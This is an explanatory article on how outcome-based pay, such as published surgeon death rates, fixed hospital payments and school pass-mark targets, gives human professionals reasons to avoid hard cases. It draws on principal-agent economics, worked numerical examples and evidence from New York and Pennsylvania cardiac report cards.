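# Outcome-based pay for human professionals and the avoidance of hard cases

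## Outcome-based pay and hard cases

Outcome-based pay makes a professional's money, reputation or regulatory standing depend on measured results rather than on hours worked or services delivered. It applies to surgeons in states that publish their patients' death rates, lawyers who collect a fee only if they win, and schools that a government ranks by test scores. They can improve their measured results by doing better work, but also by changing which cases they take or which cases enter the figures. Economists call the second method selection, and it can leave patients, pupils or clients worse off while the published numbers improve.

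### Why anyone pays for results

Economists call whoever pays for or judges a piece of work the principal, and whoever does the work the agent. A client is the principal of a lawyer, and an education ministry is the principal of a school. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, attributes the difficulty between principal and agent to a conflict of interests combined with a problem of measurement. The principal could pay a fixed salary if the agent always acted in both parties' interest, or pay for the right actions directly if the principal could watch everything the agent did. Usually neither condition holds. A patient under anaesthetic cannot watch the surgeon, and most patients could not judge the work if they did. But the patient's family and a health department can see whether the patient lived, so it is natural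 to base the surgeon's reward on survival.

Results are imperfect evidence of effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a manager whose pay follows the firm's share price. Share prices rise and fall with the whole economy, so the manager is rewarded or penalized for luck, and the owners would do better to compare the firm with others in its industry. In 1979 Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately showed that pay should generally depend on every outcome that provides information about what the agent did. A related result is that the more outside factors obscure the link between effort and performance, the less pay should depend on performance. Holmström and Paul Milgrom added in 1991 that agents with several tasks will shift their effort towards those the principal can measure, as when teachers paid on test scores spend too little time on creativity and independent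 thinking.

The agents in these examples choose how hard to work, and at what. Surgeons and lawyers often choose for whom as well.

### The kinds of scheme

New York State has collected results for heart surgery since 1989. Under its Department of Health's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*, it publishes death rates every year for named hospitals and physicians. The reward for good results is largely reputation. For example, the hospital group Northwell advertises that one of its hospitals had a death rate of 0.58% for a heart-valve procedure, adjusted for how ill the patients were, compared with 2.22% statewide.

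In pay-for-performance medicine, a health service or insurer pays doctors extra when enough of their patients reach a target, such as a blood pressure below a set level. UK general practice adopted a large scheme of this kind in 2004.

Under school accountability, a government judges each school by its pupils' test scores or by the share who pass. A school with poor results may face anything from embarrassment to closure.

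A lawyer on a contingency fee takes a share of whatever the client wins, and nothing if the client loses. The lawyer therefore has to decide beforehand which claims are worth the risk of losing.

When a government or an employer pays an insurer a fixed sum for each member, the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. This is not outcome-based pay, because nobody measures a result, but it creates the same reason to avoid hard cases. The insurer loses money on any member whose care costs more than the fixed sum, however well it does its job.

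### The work, the case and chance

Report cards for hospitals and schools measure outcomes that depend on both the skill and effort of the producer and the characteristics of the patients or students (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002, *Is More Information Better?*). Doctors have long known this. Ernest Amory Codman, a Boston surgeon, opened a small private hospital in 1911 and published what happened to every patient. For each disappointing result, he asked whether the fault lay with "the surgeon, the disease, or the patient". In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (1918), he marked the cases with letter codes. Four codes stood for the hospital's own errors, in skill, judgement, diagnosis, and care or equipment. Others stood for a disease nobody could have cured, a patient who refused treatment, and the "calamities of surgery" over which surgeons had no known control.

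A death rate combines all of these. Suppose two surgeons are equally skilled, so that each loses 1 in 100 low-risk patients and 5 in 100 high-risk ones. They differ only in which patients they operate on.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 300, of whom 3 die | 100, of whom 1 dies |
| High-risk patients | 100, of whom 5 die | 300, of whom 15 die |
| All patients | 400, of whom 8 die | 400, of whom 16 die |
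| Death rate | 2% | 4% |

Surgeon B looks twice as dangerous. A patient who chose A on the strength of the last row would gain nothing by it.

New York's 2015 figures on coronary bypass surgery, in which the surgeon grafts a vessel around a blocked artery of the heart, show something similar on a smaller scale. *Comparative clinical outcomes and mortality risk in coronary artery bypass grafting* (Faizabadi, Farshid and colleagues, 2025) reprints them. NewYork-Presbyterian's Columbia hospital lost 8 of 387 patients (2.07%), and St. Joseph's Hospital in Syracuse lost 6 of 382 (1.57%). Based on the patients' condition, the state's statistical model predicted death rates of 2.06% at Columbia and 1.59% at St. Joseph's, so each hospital did almost exactly as well as expected. After the state adjusted for the difference in patients, the rates were 1.56% and 1.54%, compared with a statewide average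 of 1.56%. The expected rate is a benchmark, and setting it from each patient's recorded characteristics is called risk adjustment.

Chance also affects these numbers. The raw gap between the hospitals is two deaths in a year, and the 95% confidence interval around Columbia's adjusted rate runs from 0.67% to 3.08%, which is consistent with a hospital much better than average or a good deal worse. Even large differences in care may explain less of the variation in death rates than one would expect. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* reports a calculation by Mant and Hicks in which quality of care explained only half the variation in heart-attack deaths among hypothetical hospitals whose adherence to good practice ranged from 0% to 100%.

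Risk adjustment is also limited in a way that matters for selection, because analysts can adjust only for recorded information. Dranove and colleagues point out that doctors are likely to know more about their patients than even a very detailed database contains. For example, two patients' files may both list diabetes, but the surgeon can see which patient is sicker.

### Case mix, denominators and hard cases

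An agent's case mix is the balance of easier and harder cases they handle. In the table, Surgeon B has the harder case mix. The denominator is the set of cases that a success or failure rate covers, and it can matter as much as anything the surgeons do.

A dispute from the 1860s shows how much a hospital's death rate depends on how it is calculated. *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) recounts how Florence Nightingale printed a table in 1863 that gave 24 London hospitals a death rate of 90.84%. The statistician William Farr had calculated the figures by dividing all the deaths of 1861 by the number of patients in the hospitals on a single day, 8 April. Dividing a year's deaths by everyone treated during the year gave about 10%. Farr thought it unfair to compare deaths without allowing for length of stay, since hospitals that kept patients longer had more time to observe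 deaths. Patients stayed an average of 39 days at one London hospital and 27 at two in Dublin. Critics reasonably replied that the public would read 90% as the chance that a patient admitted to hospital would die.

Hospitals of the period also influenced which patients counted in their death rates. Some left out patients who died within 24 hours of arriving, arguing that they had already been dying. Many provincial hospitals refused people with tuberculosis or fevers and people near death, while the city hospitals took everyone and were still compared with them. Nightingale complained of hospitals that discharged incurable patients, who died days later in another institution and were counted in its deaths instead. The choice of method still affects how hospitals compare. When Shahian, Wolf and Iezzoni (2010) compared four common ways of calculating hospital-wide death rates, 12 of the 28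 hospitals that came out worse than expected by one method came out better than expected by at least one other. They suggest that the lack of standard rules about which patients to count may be part of the reason.

A hard case is one whose chance of the rewarded result is lower, or whose cost is higher, than the pay rule allows for, so the same case can be hard under one rule and easy under another. An 80-year-old with a failing heart is a hard case for a surgeon whose raw death rate is published in the newspaper. If the state raises the surgeon's benchmark death rate by the patient's full extra risk, the patient is no longer a hard case, and a surgeon who is unusually good with such patients might be glad of the referral. A patient whose illness responds perfectly to a very expensive drug is an easy case for a doctor scored on survival but a hard one for an insurer on a fixed payment. A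 lawsuit that is certain to win a tiny sum is a hard case for a lawyer paid a percentage of it. For a school judged on its pass rate, a pupil far below the pass mark is a hard case, but a brilliant pupil is worth no more than one who barely passes.

An agent who weighs the likely reward of each case against its cost has a reason to turn away cases that the pay rule undervalues. Colleagues may or may not consider those cases difficult, so difficulty in the ordinary sense is a poor guide to whom an agent will avoid.

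### Codman's warning

Codman, who believed in measurement, saw the danger before the First World War. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes his "end result idea" that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, ask why. He wanted hospitals to promote surgeons based on their results rather than seniority. He even suggested that patients should pay nothing unless they got well, and offered to work on those terms himself.

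In 1913 Codman asked whether surgeons who thought too much about mortality would "fail to do desperate operations which we should do". *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reprints the passage and calls it probably the earliest commentary on the subject. Codman's example was the removal of the stomach for cancer. He thought a death rate as high as 50% was justifiable, since surgeons ought to operate on unfavourable cases as well as favourable ones. He supposed that most of his colleagues would accept a 50% chance of survival in skilled hands if they had the cancer themselves. But he doubted that any surgeon in private practice had a strong enough reputation to survive such a death rate.

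Codman answered that the most skilled surgeons should do these operations. He asked whether the operations belonged to "the man anxious to make a reputation" or to one who already had it. He said the surgeon would need great skill, special training on animals, plenty of opportunity to practise the operation, and a name secure enough that the deaths would not ruin him. A secure name would protect the surgeon from the effects of poor results without making him more able, so Codman evidently thought that skill alone would not get the operations done. In his 1918 book he added that a hospital could pay for the care of patients whose recovery was so doubtful that "practical" men saw "no credit or profit" in attending them.

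He did not propose adjusting the death rates for case mix. Donabedian observes that the idea never occurred to him, perhaps because he judged every failure individually and had less need of it. He also gave no count of operations that surgeons had declined. He based his prediction on the incentive, although some heart surgeons admitted in surveys some eighty years later to doing what he feared.

### When declining is right

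Codman turned patients away too. He wrote that his hospital had never refused anyone because the condition was grave or the operation critical, but did not agree to take every case. After studying his results, he listed conditions he would no longer treat, including certain collarbone fractures in young women who wore low-necked gowns. He had left one such patient with an unsightly lump. He thought a local hospital should accept only patients it could cure or relieve and leave harder cases to hospitals better able to treat them.

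Shahian and colleagues draw the same distinction for modern heart surgery. A refusal is harmful when it denies an operation to a high-risk patient who might have benefited, because the surgeon fears for reputation, referrals, hospital privileges or pay. Other refusals do good, either by sparing the patient and family a hopeless operation or by sending the patient to a surgeon with better results. Claims that an operation would be hopeless need care, because a surgeon worried about a score has a motive to make them. Shahian and colleagues also acknowledge that risk is difficult to estimate accurately, even for very sick patients. The surgeon's motive is not a reliable test of whether a refusal was harmful, since a surgeon who refuses purely out of self-protection may still, by accident, send the patient somewhere better.

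Turning away a high-risk patient can be harmful avoidance or proper referral, depending on what happens to the patient afterwards. The surgeon's own figures do not include this. Suppose Surgeon B now stops operating on high-risk patients altogether, and B's death rate drops from 4% to 1%. If nobody else will take the 300 patients, and 20 in 100 of them die without surgery, 60 die, compared with 15 if B had operated. If they all go to a specialist who loses 3 in 100, 9 die. B's published rate is 1% either way. Dranove and colleagues raise this objection against much of the early research on report cards, which looked only at patients who had the operation. The death rate among those patients can fall while it rises among everyone who would previously have had the operation.

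## How a paid agent decides which cases to take

One can write Surgeon B's decision about any single patient as a short sum. The surgeon takes case *i* if

*b*(*pᵢ* − *rᵢ*) + *f* − *cᵢ* ≥ 0

Here *b* is the reward for a success, *pᵢ* the surgeon's own estimate of the chance of success, *rᵢ* the benchmark, *f* the flat fee for operating, and *cᵢ* the cost of the case to the surgeon in time, staff and materials. If the reward is reputation, *b* is a guess at the value of the future referrals a good result brings.

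Suppose a success is worth $10,000, the benchmark is a 90% success rate, and the surgeon's fee exceeds the cost of operating by $800. Relative to the benchmark, the surgeon gains $1,000 from a success and loses $9,000 from a failure. A patient with a 95% chance of success is worth an average of $500 on results plus $800 on the fee, or $1,300 in all, so the surgeon operates. A patient with an 80% chance loses the surgeon an average of $1,000 on results, or $200 after adding the $800, so the surgeon refuses. The surgeon breaks even on a patient with an 82% chance.

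This is a simplification. Few surgeons do the arithmetic, and it leaves out the law, professional duty and the wish to help. It also assumes a free place on the operating list. A surgeon with a full list compares patients with one another, and may turn away one worth $300 to take one worth $1,300.

The surgeon's calculation leaves out how much each patient would benefit. If the first patient would have a 93% chance of surviving without the operation and the second a 40% chance, the surgeon accepts the patient whose chance the operation would raise by 2 percentage points and refuses the one whose chance it would raise by 40.

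Paying for results also encourages better work, because better work raises *p*. If $300 of extra preparation lifted the second patient's chance from 80% to 90%, the patient would be worth $500 to the surgeon, who would operate. If the same preparation cost $900, the patient would be worth −$100 and the surgeon would do better to refuse. Whether the reward produces better care or a different set of patients depends on which is cheaper for the surgeon in each case.

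Refusing a patient also takes effort, because the doctor has to find a pretext, such as a lack of facilities or a poor chance of success, or persuade the patient to go elsewhere. *Creaming and Dumping* (Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel, 2014) includes this effort in a model of public hospitals that send some of their patients to private clinics. Salaried doctors in the model gain only an easier workload from selecting patients, so they try to pass on severe cases only when an hour spent doing so saves more than an hour of treatment. Doctors who also have a private practice start picking out easy patients for it only once their share in private work is large enough. In the example above, a surgeon who expected a refusal to cost $300 in time and annoyed colleagues would operate on the patient worth −$200.

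### Three reasons to select

If every benchmark matched the patient's true chance of success, the first term of the sum would average zero, and results would give no reason to prefer one patient to another. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why sceptics expect surgeons to select patients even when a state adjusts its published death rates for risk.

The most familiar of these is private information. Suppose the two patients above have identical files, so both get a benchmark of 90%. That benchmark is right on average if two-thirds of the patients with such files resemble the first patient and one-third resemble the second. A surgeon who can tell them apart, and operates only on the first kind, will report 95% success against an expected 90% without having improved.

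Costs can vary just as widely among patients whom a payer treats as alike. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each diagnosis-related group, a category of patients with similar diagnoses or procedures. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1987 study by Dranove of three Chicago-area hospitals, which found that the standard deviation of cost was larger than the mean in one-sixth of the groups. Some of that variation is due to chance, and a hospital can select patients only on the part it can predict.

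Weak surgeons have a motive to avoid hard cases even if they have no private information. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2 of 100 easy patients and a weak one loses 3, while of 100 hard patients they lose 10 and 20. Anyone would attribute a difference of one death to chance, but a difference of ten is harder to explain that way. The weak surgeon can therefore pass for a good one by operating only on easy patients. This argument assumes that skill matters more for very ill patients. Dranove and colleagues note that sick patients are more willing to travel and pay to reach a high-quality hospital, which they call circumstantial evidence for this assumption. If it is right, the best surgeons have less reason to avoid the sickest patients.

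The remaining reason to avoid hard cases is that their results depend more on luck, and even a benchmark that is right on average doesn't protect the surgeon from it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a formula for the effect of this risk. To a risk-averse agent, work with uncertain pay is worth the average pay, minus the cost of the work, minus half the agent's degree of risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the pay. The formula is exact when luck is normally distributed and the agent has one particular form of risk aversion, and it is a rough guide when the result is either success or failure.

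If each of the two patients has a fair benchmark, 95% for one and 80% for the other, both are worth $800 to the surgeon before any allowance for risk. The variance of the reward is *b*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is 4.75 million for the first patient and 16 million for the second. If the surgeon is cautious enough to count the second patient's risk as a cost of $1,200, the first patient's risk costs about $356. The first patient is then worth about $444 and the second −$400, so the surgeon refuses the second patient even though the benchmark is fair.

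Small samples and sharp penalties make this worse. Suppose a health department flags any surgeon whose yearly failure rate is more than 10 percentage points above the expected rate, and a flag costs the surgeon $200,000 in lost work. Suppose also that every surgeon is exactly as good as expected.

| Patients in the year | Chance of success for each | Chance of a flag | Expected cost of a flag, per patient |
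|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 95% | 1.6% | $159 |
| 20 hard | 80% | 8.7% | $867 |

The hard patients now cost the surgeon more than the $800 margin on the fee, even if the surgeon doesn't mind risk. The department penalizes bad luck and pays nothing for good luck, so a wider spread of results can only hurt. With 200 hard patients a year instead of 20, the chance of a flag drops below 1 in 1,000. Dranove and colleagues make the same point about reputation, that a few deaths that put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking hurt more than an equal run of good luck helps.

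### Two hospitals competing for patients

So far the surgeon has only accepted or refused patients, but a hospital that accepts a patient must also decide how much care to provide. Economists call the first choice the extensive margin and the second the intensive margin. Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, modelled both at once. Two hospitals compete for patients who differ in how ill they are, and each chooses its services taking the other's choices into account. Ellis compared the result with what would be best for society. The hospitals' pay does not depend on outcomes, so the first term of the acceptance rule drops out and hard cases differ from others only in costing more to treat.

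A hospital that is reimbursed for its costs gives every patient too many services, because services attract patients and somebody else pays for them. When hospitals instead receive a fixed payment per patient, they give too many services to the mildly ill, which Ellis calls creaming, and too few to the severely ill, which is called skimping. They may also refuse to treat the most severe cases, which is called dumping.

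Suppose, for example, that hospitals receive a fixed $10,000 per patient, and that the care worth giving costs $6,000 for a mildly ill patient and $14,000 for a severely ill one. Hospitals can earn $4,000 on each mildly ill patient, so they compete for these patients by offering longer stays or more tests, even when the extras are no longer worth their cost. A severely ill patient who receives all the care worth giving loses the hospital $4,000, so it has no financial reason to compete for that patient and a strong one to provide less care.

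Ellis also found that every hospital that refuses some patients (dumping) gives too little care to the most severely ill patients it accepts (skimping). Treating the sickest patient it still accepts leaves a hospital no better or worse off than refusing, so it gains nothing by outbidding its rival for that patient. Only concern for the patient keeps it from cutting that patient's care, and a hospital that values a dollar of benefit to the patient at less than a dollar of its own profit will provide too few services. A count of refusals therefore understates the effect of the incentive, because it leaves out patients who are accepted but undertreated.

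Competition between hospitals mainly helps the patients they want to treat. Kifmann and Siciliani (2016), in *Average-Cost Pricing and Dynamic Selection Incentives in the Hospital Sector*, note that hospitals paid a fixed price may cut quality, particularly if patients don't respond by going elsewhere. A hospital with no rival could give poor care even to the mildly ill. Adding a rival protects these patients, and may lead to them getting too much care, but it does little for patients whom neither hospital wants to treat.

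*Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers* (Newhouse, 1996) explains why payers adopted fixed payments. Under the older American system, in which doctors charged for each service, doctors and insurers had little reason to avoid the sick, but nobody had much reason to avoid waste. Newhouse cites a study in which between a sixth and a third of three common procedures brought the patient no benefit or did harm. A fixed payment encourages efficiency because the hospital keeps whatever it saves. But if the payment is the same for every patient in a mixed group, the hospital also has a strong incentive to select those who are cheaper to treat. Newhouse treats this as a trade-off in which neither extreme works well, and argues for a mixture of the two kinds of payment.

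The level of payment matters as well as its form. Acquatella and colleagues point out that generous enough fees for each service can make the sickest patients the most profitable, because they need the most services. When Medicare paid more for each dose of Epogen, a drug for anaemia in kidney patients, than the drug cost, clinics gave more of it than patients needed. Use fell once Medicare included the drug in a fixed payment. This shows that payment can strongly affect how much clinics do for the patients they have, but not whether clinics would also turn patients away.

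### Concern for the patient

In Kifmann and Siciliani's model, a hospital treats a patient if the fixed price is at least the cost of treating the patient minus α times the patient's benefit. α measures the hospital's concern for patients, from 0 if it cares only about money to 1 if it values the benefit in full. Even a small α can change the decision. If the operation is worth $50,000 to the patient with an 80% chance, and the surgeon values that benefit at one cent on the dollar, the patient's value to the surgeon rises by $500, from −$200 to $300.

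Kifmann and Siciliani say that α could include worries about reputation, pressure from colleagues and fear of being sued, as well as kindness. A hospital might keep treating unprofitable patients for any of these reasons, and some would disappear faster than others if the payment became less generous. More concern for patients is not always better for society. Because the hospital receives the price as well as the satisfaction of helping, one with a high α may treat patients whose benefit is smaller than the cost of treating them.

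The harm done by turning away the sickest patients also depends on how much they would gain from treatment. Kifmann and Siciliani allow for them to gain either more or less than other patients. Someone with severe arthritis may gain more from a new hip than someone with mild arthritis, while a complicated operation may do most for people strong enough to recover from it. In the second case, a hospital that turns away severely ill patients for financial reasons may be turning away some who should not have the operation anyway.

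Their main result concerns how refusing patients affects later prices. Many countries set the price for a diagnosis at the average cost of patients treated for it a year or two earlier. Suppose patients' costs are spread evenly between $2,000 and $10,000 and the price starts at $8,000. Hospitals with no concern for patients take everyone who costs up to $8,000. The average cost of those patients is $5,000, which becomes the next price. Hospitals then take only patients who cost up to $5,000, the average falls to $3,500, and the price keeps falling towards $2,000, making more patients unprofitable each time.

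Hospitals with a high α can start the opposite process. They accept some patients at a loss, so average cost exceeds the price, the price rises, and in the model it may keep rising until hospitals treat everybody. The model assumes identical hospitals that can refuse any patient, so complete collapse is an extreme case, and the direction of change is more believable than the end point.

A benchmark for results can move in the same way. Acquatella and colleagues describe a scheme for primary care doctors in which the benchmark rises with average performance, so that doctors have to keep improving. But average performance also rises when doctors drop hard cases whose difficulty isn't fully captured by risk adjustment. If the benchmark in the surgeon's calculation rose from 90% to 93%, the break-even chance would rise from 82% to 85%. The surgeon would then have reason to refuse a patient with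 an 84% chance, whom they accepted last year.

### Work that earns nothing

The cases an agent has accepted still compete with one another, and with everything else the agent might do, for time and attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of agents with several tasks, the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome.

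Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the builder shifts all effort to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless to the owner without some of that unmeasured care, the best contract among those in which pay rises in a straight line with the measured result is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

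The proof holds only if the builder does some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. If the builder would do nothing for a fixed price, the owner would have to pay for something measurable and accept the consequences. The argument for fixed pay therefore depends on how much surgeons or teachers would in fact do for hard cases without a reward.

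The tasks in the model can also be kinds of case. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an agent who acts differently in different circumstances is, mathematically, dividing effort among several tasks. A surgeon whose score covers deaths after bypass surgery can spend an afternoon on a patient who counts towards it, or on finding a better hospital for a patient who will never have the operation. Only the first can improve the score, so the surgeon has a reason to choose it even without disliking difficult patients.

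Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence on how firms pay. Fast-food franchise owners keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchise owner bears any damage to the restaurant's long-run value, so strongly rewarding the owner for today's sales is less dangerous. This evidence fits the model, but it does not measure what the managers would have neglected if the company had offered them a bonus.

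### Pay per result and pass marks

The surgeon's reward in the first example is linear, meaning every success pays the same $10,000. Raising any patient's chance of success by one percentage point is therefore worth $100 to the surgeon. Linear pay can still lead the surgeon to refuse a hard case, as it did with the patient whose case was worth −$200 to the surgeon. But once the surgeon has accepted two patients, linear pay gives no reason to favour one unless the same effort would raise that patient's chance more.

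A pass mark does give such a reason. Suppose extra tutoring would add 5 marks to any pupil's score. One school receives $10 for every mark, and another receives $200 for every pupil who reaches 50.

| Score without tutoring | Score with tutoring | Gain at $10 a mark | Gain at $200 a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | $50 | $0 |
| 47 | 52 | $50 | $200 |
| 80 | 85 | $50 | $0 |

When pay depends on how many pupils reach the pass mark, only the middle pupil is worth tutoring. In reality the school cannot predict scores exactly, so tutoring might help any pupil near the mark to pass, and its value to the school falls the further a pupil is from the mark.

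A payment threshold may apply to the agent's whole record rather than to each case. Suppose a clinic receives $50,000 if at least 16 of its 20 patients reach a health target. If 15 of the first 19 have reached it, the entire bonus depends on the last patient. If 16 have reached it, or only 14, the last patient's result doesn't affect the bonus.

A threshold makes the agent's behavior depend on its results so far. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that, for an agent who works continuously and watches the results come in, the most efficient contract can be a linear one, under which the agent keeps up the same effort whatever has happened so far. Their proof rests on restrictive assumptions about luck and the agent's attitude to risk, but the intuition applies more widely. A surgeon who is one death away from a flag in November has a reason to postpone a risky operation until January,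 but no longer has that reason once flagged.

Evidence from a 2003 bonus scheme for Californian doctors fits these predictions only in part. Acquatella and colleagues report that the medical groups that had already reached the target improved least, as one would expect if the scheme gave them no reason to exceed it. But the groups that started lowest improved most, although they were furthest from the target. They may have had the easiest improvements still to make, or their starting year may have been unusually bad.

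A laboratory experiment by Oxholm and co-workers (2021), described by Acquatella and colleagues, tests the choice among patients more directly. Danish medical students allocated care under pay for performance. They gave more care to patients with a good chance of reaching the performance targets, and may have given less to those with little chance. The experiment shows that people with medical training respond to this kind of rule in a laboratory. Working doctors might respond less strongly because of their colleagues, their professional duties or the patient in the room.

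## Refusing high-risk patients when death rates are published

Published death rates for heart surgery provide the longest-running evidence on whether doctors turn patients away to protect their results. Researchers have argued over that evidence for three decades, largely because patients whom surgeons refuse don't appear in the surgical figures.

### How the report cards worked

New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, worried about high death rates after bypass surgery at some of the state's hospitals. Raw rates did not account for how ill the patients were, so Edward Hannan, Mark Chassin and others set up a register that recorded each patient's condition as well as the result, as Shahian and colleagues recount.

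*Short-term Deaths After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Discharge* (Hannan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes how New York calculates a hospital's adjusted death rate. The state adds up the patients' predicted risks of death to get a predicted number of deaths, divides the actual deaths by that number, and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate. If 12 patients die where the model predicted 8, and the statewide rate is 2%, the hospital's adjusted rate is 3%. The state labels a hospital an outlier if its adjusted rate differs from the statewide rate by more than chance would readily explain.

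New York first published hospitals' bypass results in December 1990. It added results for named surgeons in 1991 according to Shahian and colleagues, or in 1992 according to Dranove and colleagues. Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon results in November 1992. Other states and the federal government had also published hospital death rates, but only New York and Pennsylvania had compulsory public reports that used clinical detail beyond the hospitals' routine discharge records.

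### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues followed about 1.77 million older Medicare patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had an operation. Surgeons can choose their patients for most bypass operations, which are planned, but they cannot choose who belongs to this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and survivors nearly always go to the nearest hospital. About 13% of the heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year.

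They then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared with the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between states, but not the effects of other events in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time.

Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. The average costs, in 1995 dollars, changed as follows between 1990 and 1994.

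| | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All states except New York and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | $4,850 to $4,511 (−7.0%) | $5,015 to $4,934 (−1.6%) | $3,657 to $3,660 (+0.1%) |
| Heart-attack patients | $3,110 to $3,373 (+8.5%) | $3,055 to $3,318 (+8.6%) | $2,660 to $2,910 (+9.4%) |

The health of heart-attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, bypass surgery went to healthier patients than before. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' earlier illness fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states.

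Surgeons lowered the average risk of their patients partly by refusing hard cases but largely by adding easy ones. The chance that a heart-attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the bypass rate hardly changed relative to the rest of the country, although it fell by about 1 point relative to the three neighbouring states.

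The evidence that sicker patients lost access is clearer for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens the blocked artery with a balloon passed through a blood vessel. Their one-year angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive treatment of sick patients. But in 1992 New York began publishing death rates for angioplasty too, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Policy change in New York leads to increased use of PCI*, so this second report card may explain some of the decline.

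Health outcomes were worse than the modest changes in treatment would suggest. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths within a year rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about timing and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount under the other. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose for both groups, though not significantly when the comparison used only neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the years studied.

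Lost angioplasties cannot account for all of this harm, even if each one had caused a readmission. For every 100 sicker patients, there were fewer than 2 lost angioplasties and about 2 extra readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues point to longer waits for treatment and changes in medical practice that they could not observe. The estimate covers at most the first four years of the report cards, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or give up bypass surgery.

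When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients in the same data who had a bypass, they found an improvement, as earlier researchers had. Deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other states. Eric Peterson and co-workers had found a relative fall of 0.7 points in deaths within 30 days and credited better care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the improvement to healthier patients.

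### Sicker patients and better hospitals

Codman wanted the most skilled surgeons to do the desperate operations, and the report cards may have moved some patients to such surgeons. Dranove and colleagues used teaching hospitals as a stand-in for good hospitals. In New York and Pennsylvania, spending on patients before their bypass surgery fell by about 17% relative to the rest of the country at other hospitals but stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals also became sicker.

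Laurent Glance and co-workers studied surgeons in New York, using operations from 1997 to 1999. Shahian and colleagues report that for every 10-point increase in a patient's predicted risk of death, the surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths was lower by 0.034. A ratio of 1 means a surgeon has as many deaths as predicted, so the sickest patients were going to only slightly better surgeons. In California, after the state released its reports, hospitals with unusually high death rates operated on patients who were less sick, and their patients' predicted death rate fell by about a quarter. The patients they no longer treated may have gone somewhere better, but the figures don't show where they went.

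Sorting of this kind helps some patients, and it can do so even while others are harmed. Dranove and colleagues found both effects in the same two states, and by their estimates the benefit did not outweigh the harm to sicker patients as a group.

### The case against widespread refusal

Several researchers object to measuring illness by the previous year's hospital spending, a measure Shahian and colleagues call idiosyncratic. More than 70% of the heart-attack patients had no such spending. Someone with a badly diseased heart who had stayed out of hospital would count as healthy, while someone who had broken a hip would count as sick. The measure could still detect a real change, since it was applied in every state, but it is weak evidence of whether surgeons refused the patients with the worst hearts.

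New York's own register provides evidence against the claim that surgeons turned away high-risk patients. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of bypass patients with a predicted death rate above 7.5% rose 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose 11.4%. Some of this difference may reflect changes in recording, because hospitals supplied the risk factors used in the predictions and now had a reason to record more of them. However, Peterson and co-workers found a similar trend in age, which is hard to exaggerate. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of New York's Medicare bypass patients who were over 80 rose from 7% to 11%.

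Given these figures, New York's surgeons probably did not stop operating on high-risk patients. The reports may still have had a smaller effect, because bypass surgery was spreading to older people across the country and might have spread faster in New York without them. Hannan and co-workers later compared New York with states that had neither public reports nor an organized improvement programme. Between 1994 and 1999, New York's bypass patients were more likely to be over 75, to have had a heart attack or to need emergency surgery, but less likely to have chronic lung disease or diseased arteries elsewhere in the body. The reports had already existed for several years by then, so this comparison cannot show whether they had changed the mix of patients.

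Surgeons in another state may have operated on patients whom New York surgeons refused. The Cleveland Clinic, a large heart hospital in Ohio, received an average of 61 bypass patients a year from New York between 1980 and 1988 and 96 a year between 1989 and 1993. The later group had a higher predicted death rate than the clinic's patients from any other area. Nowamagbe Omoigui and co-workers at the clinic thought New York's published death rates were a likely cause.

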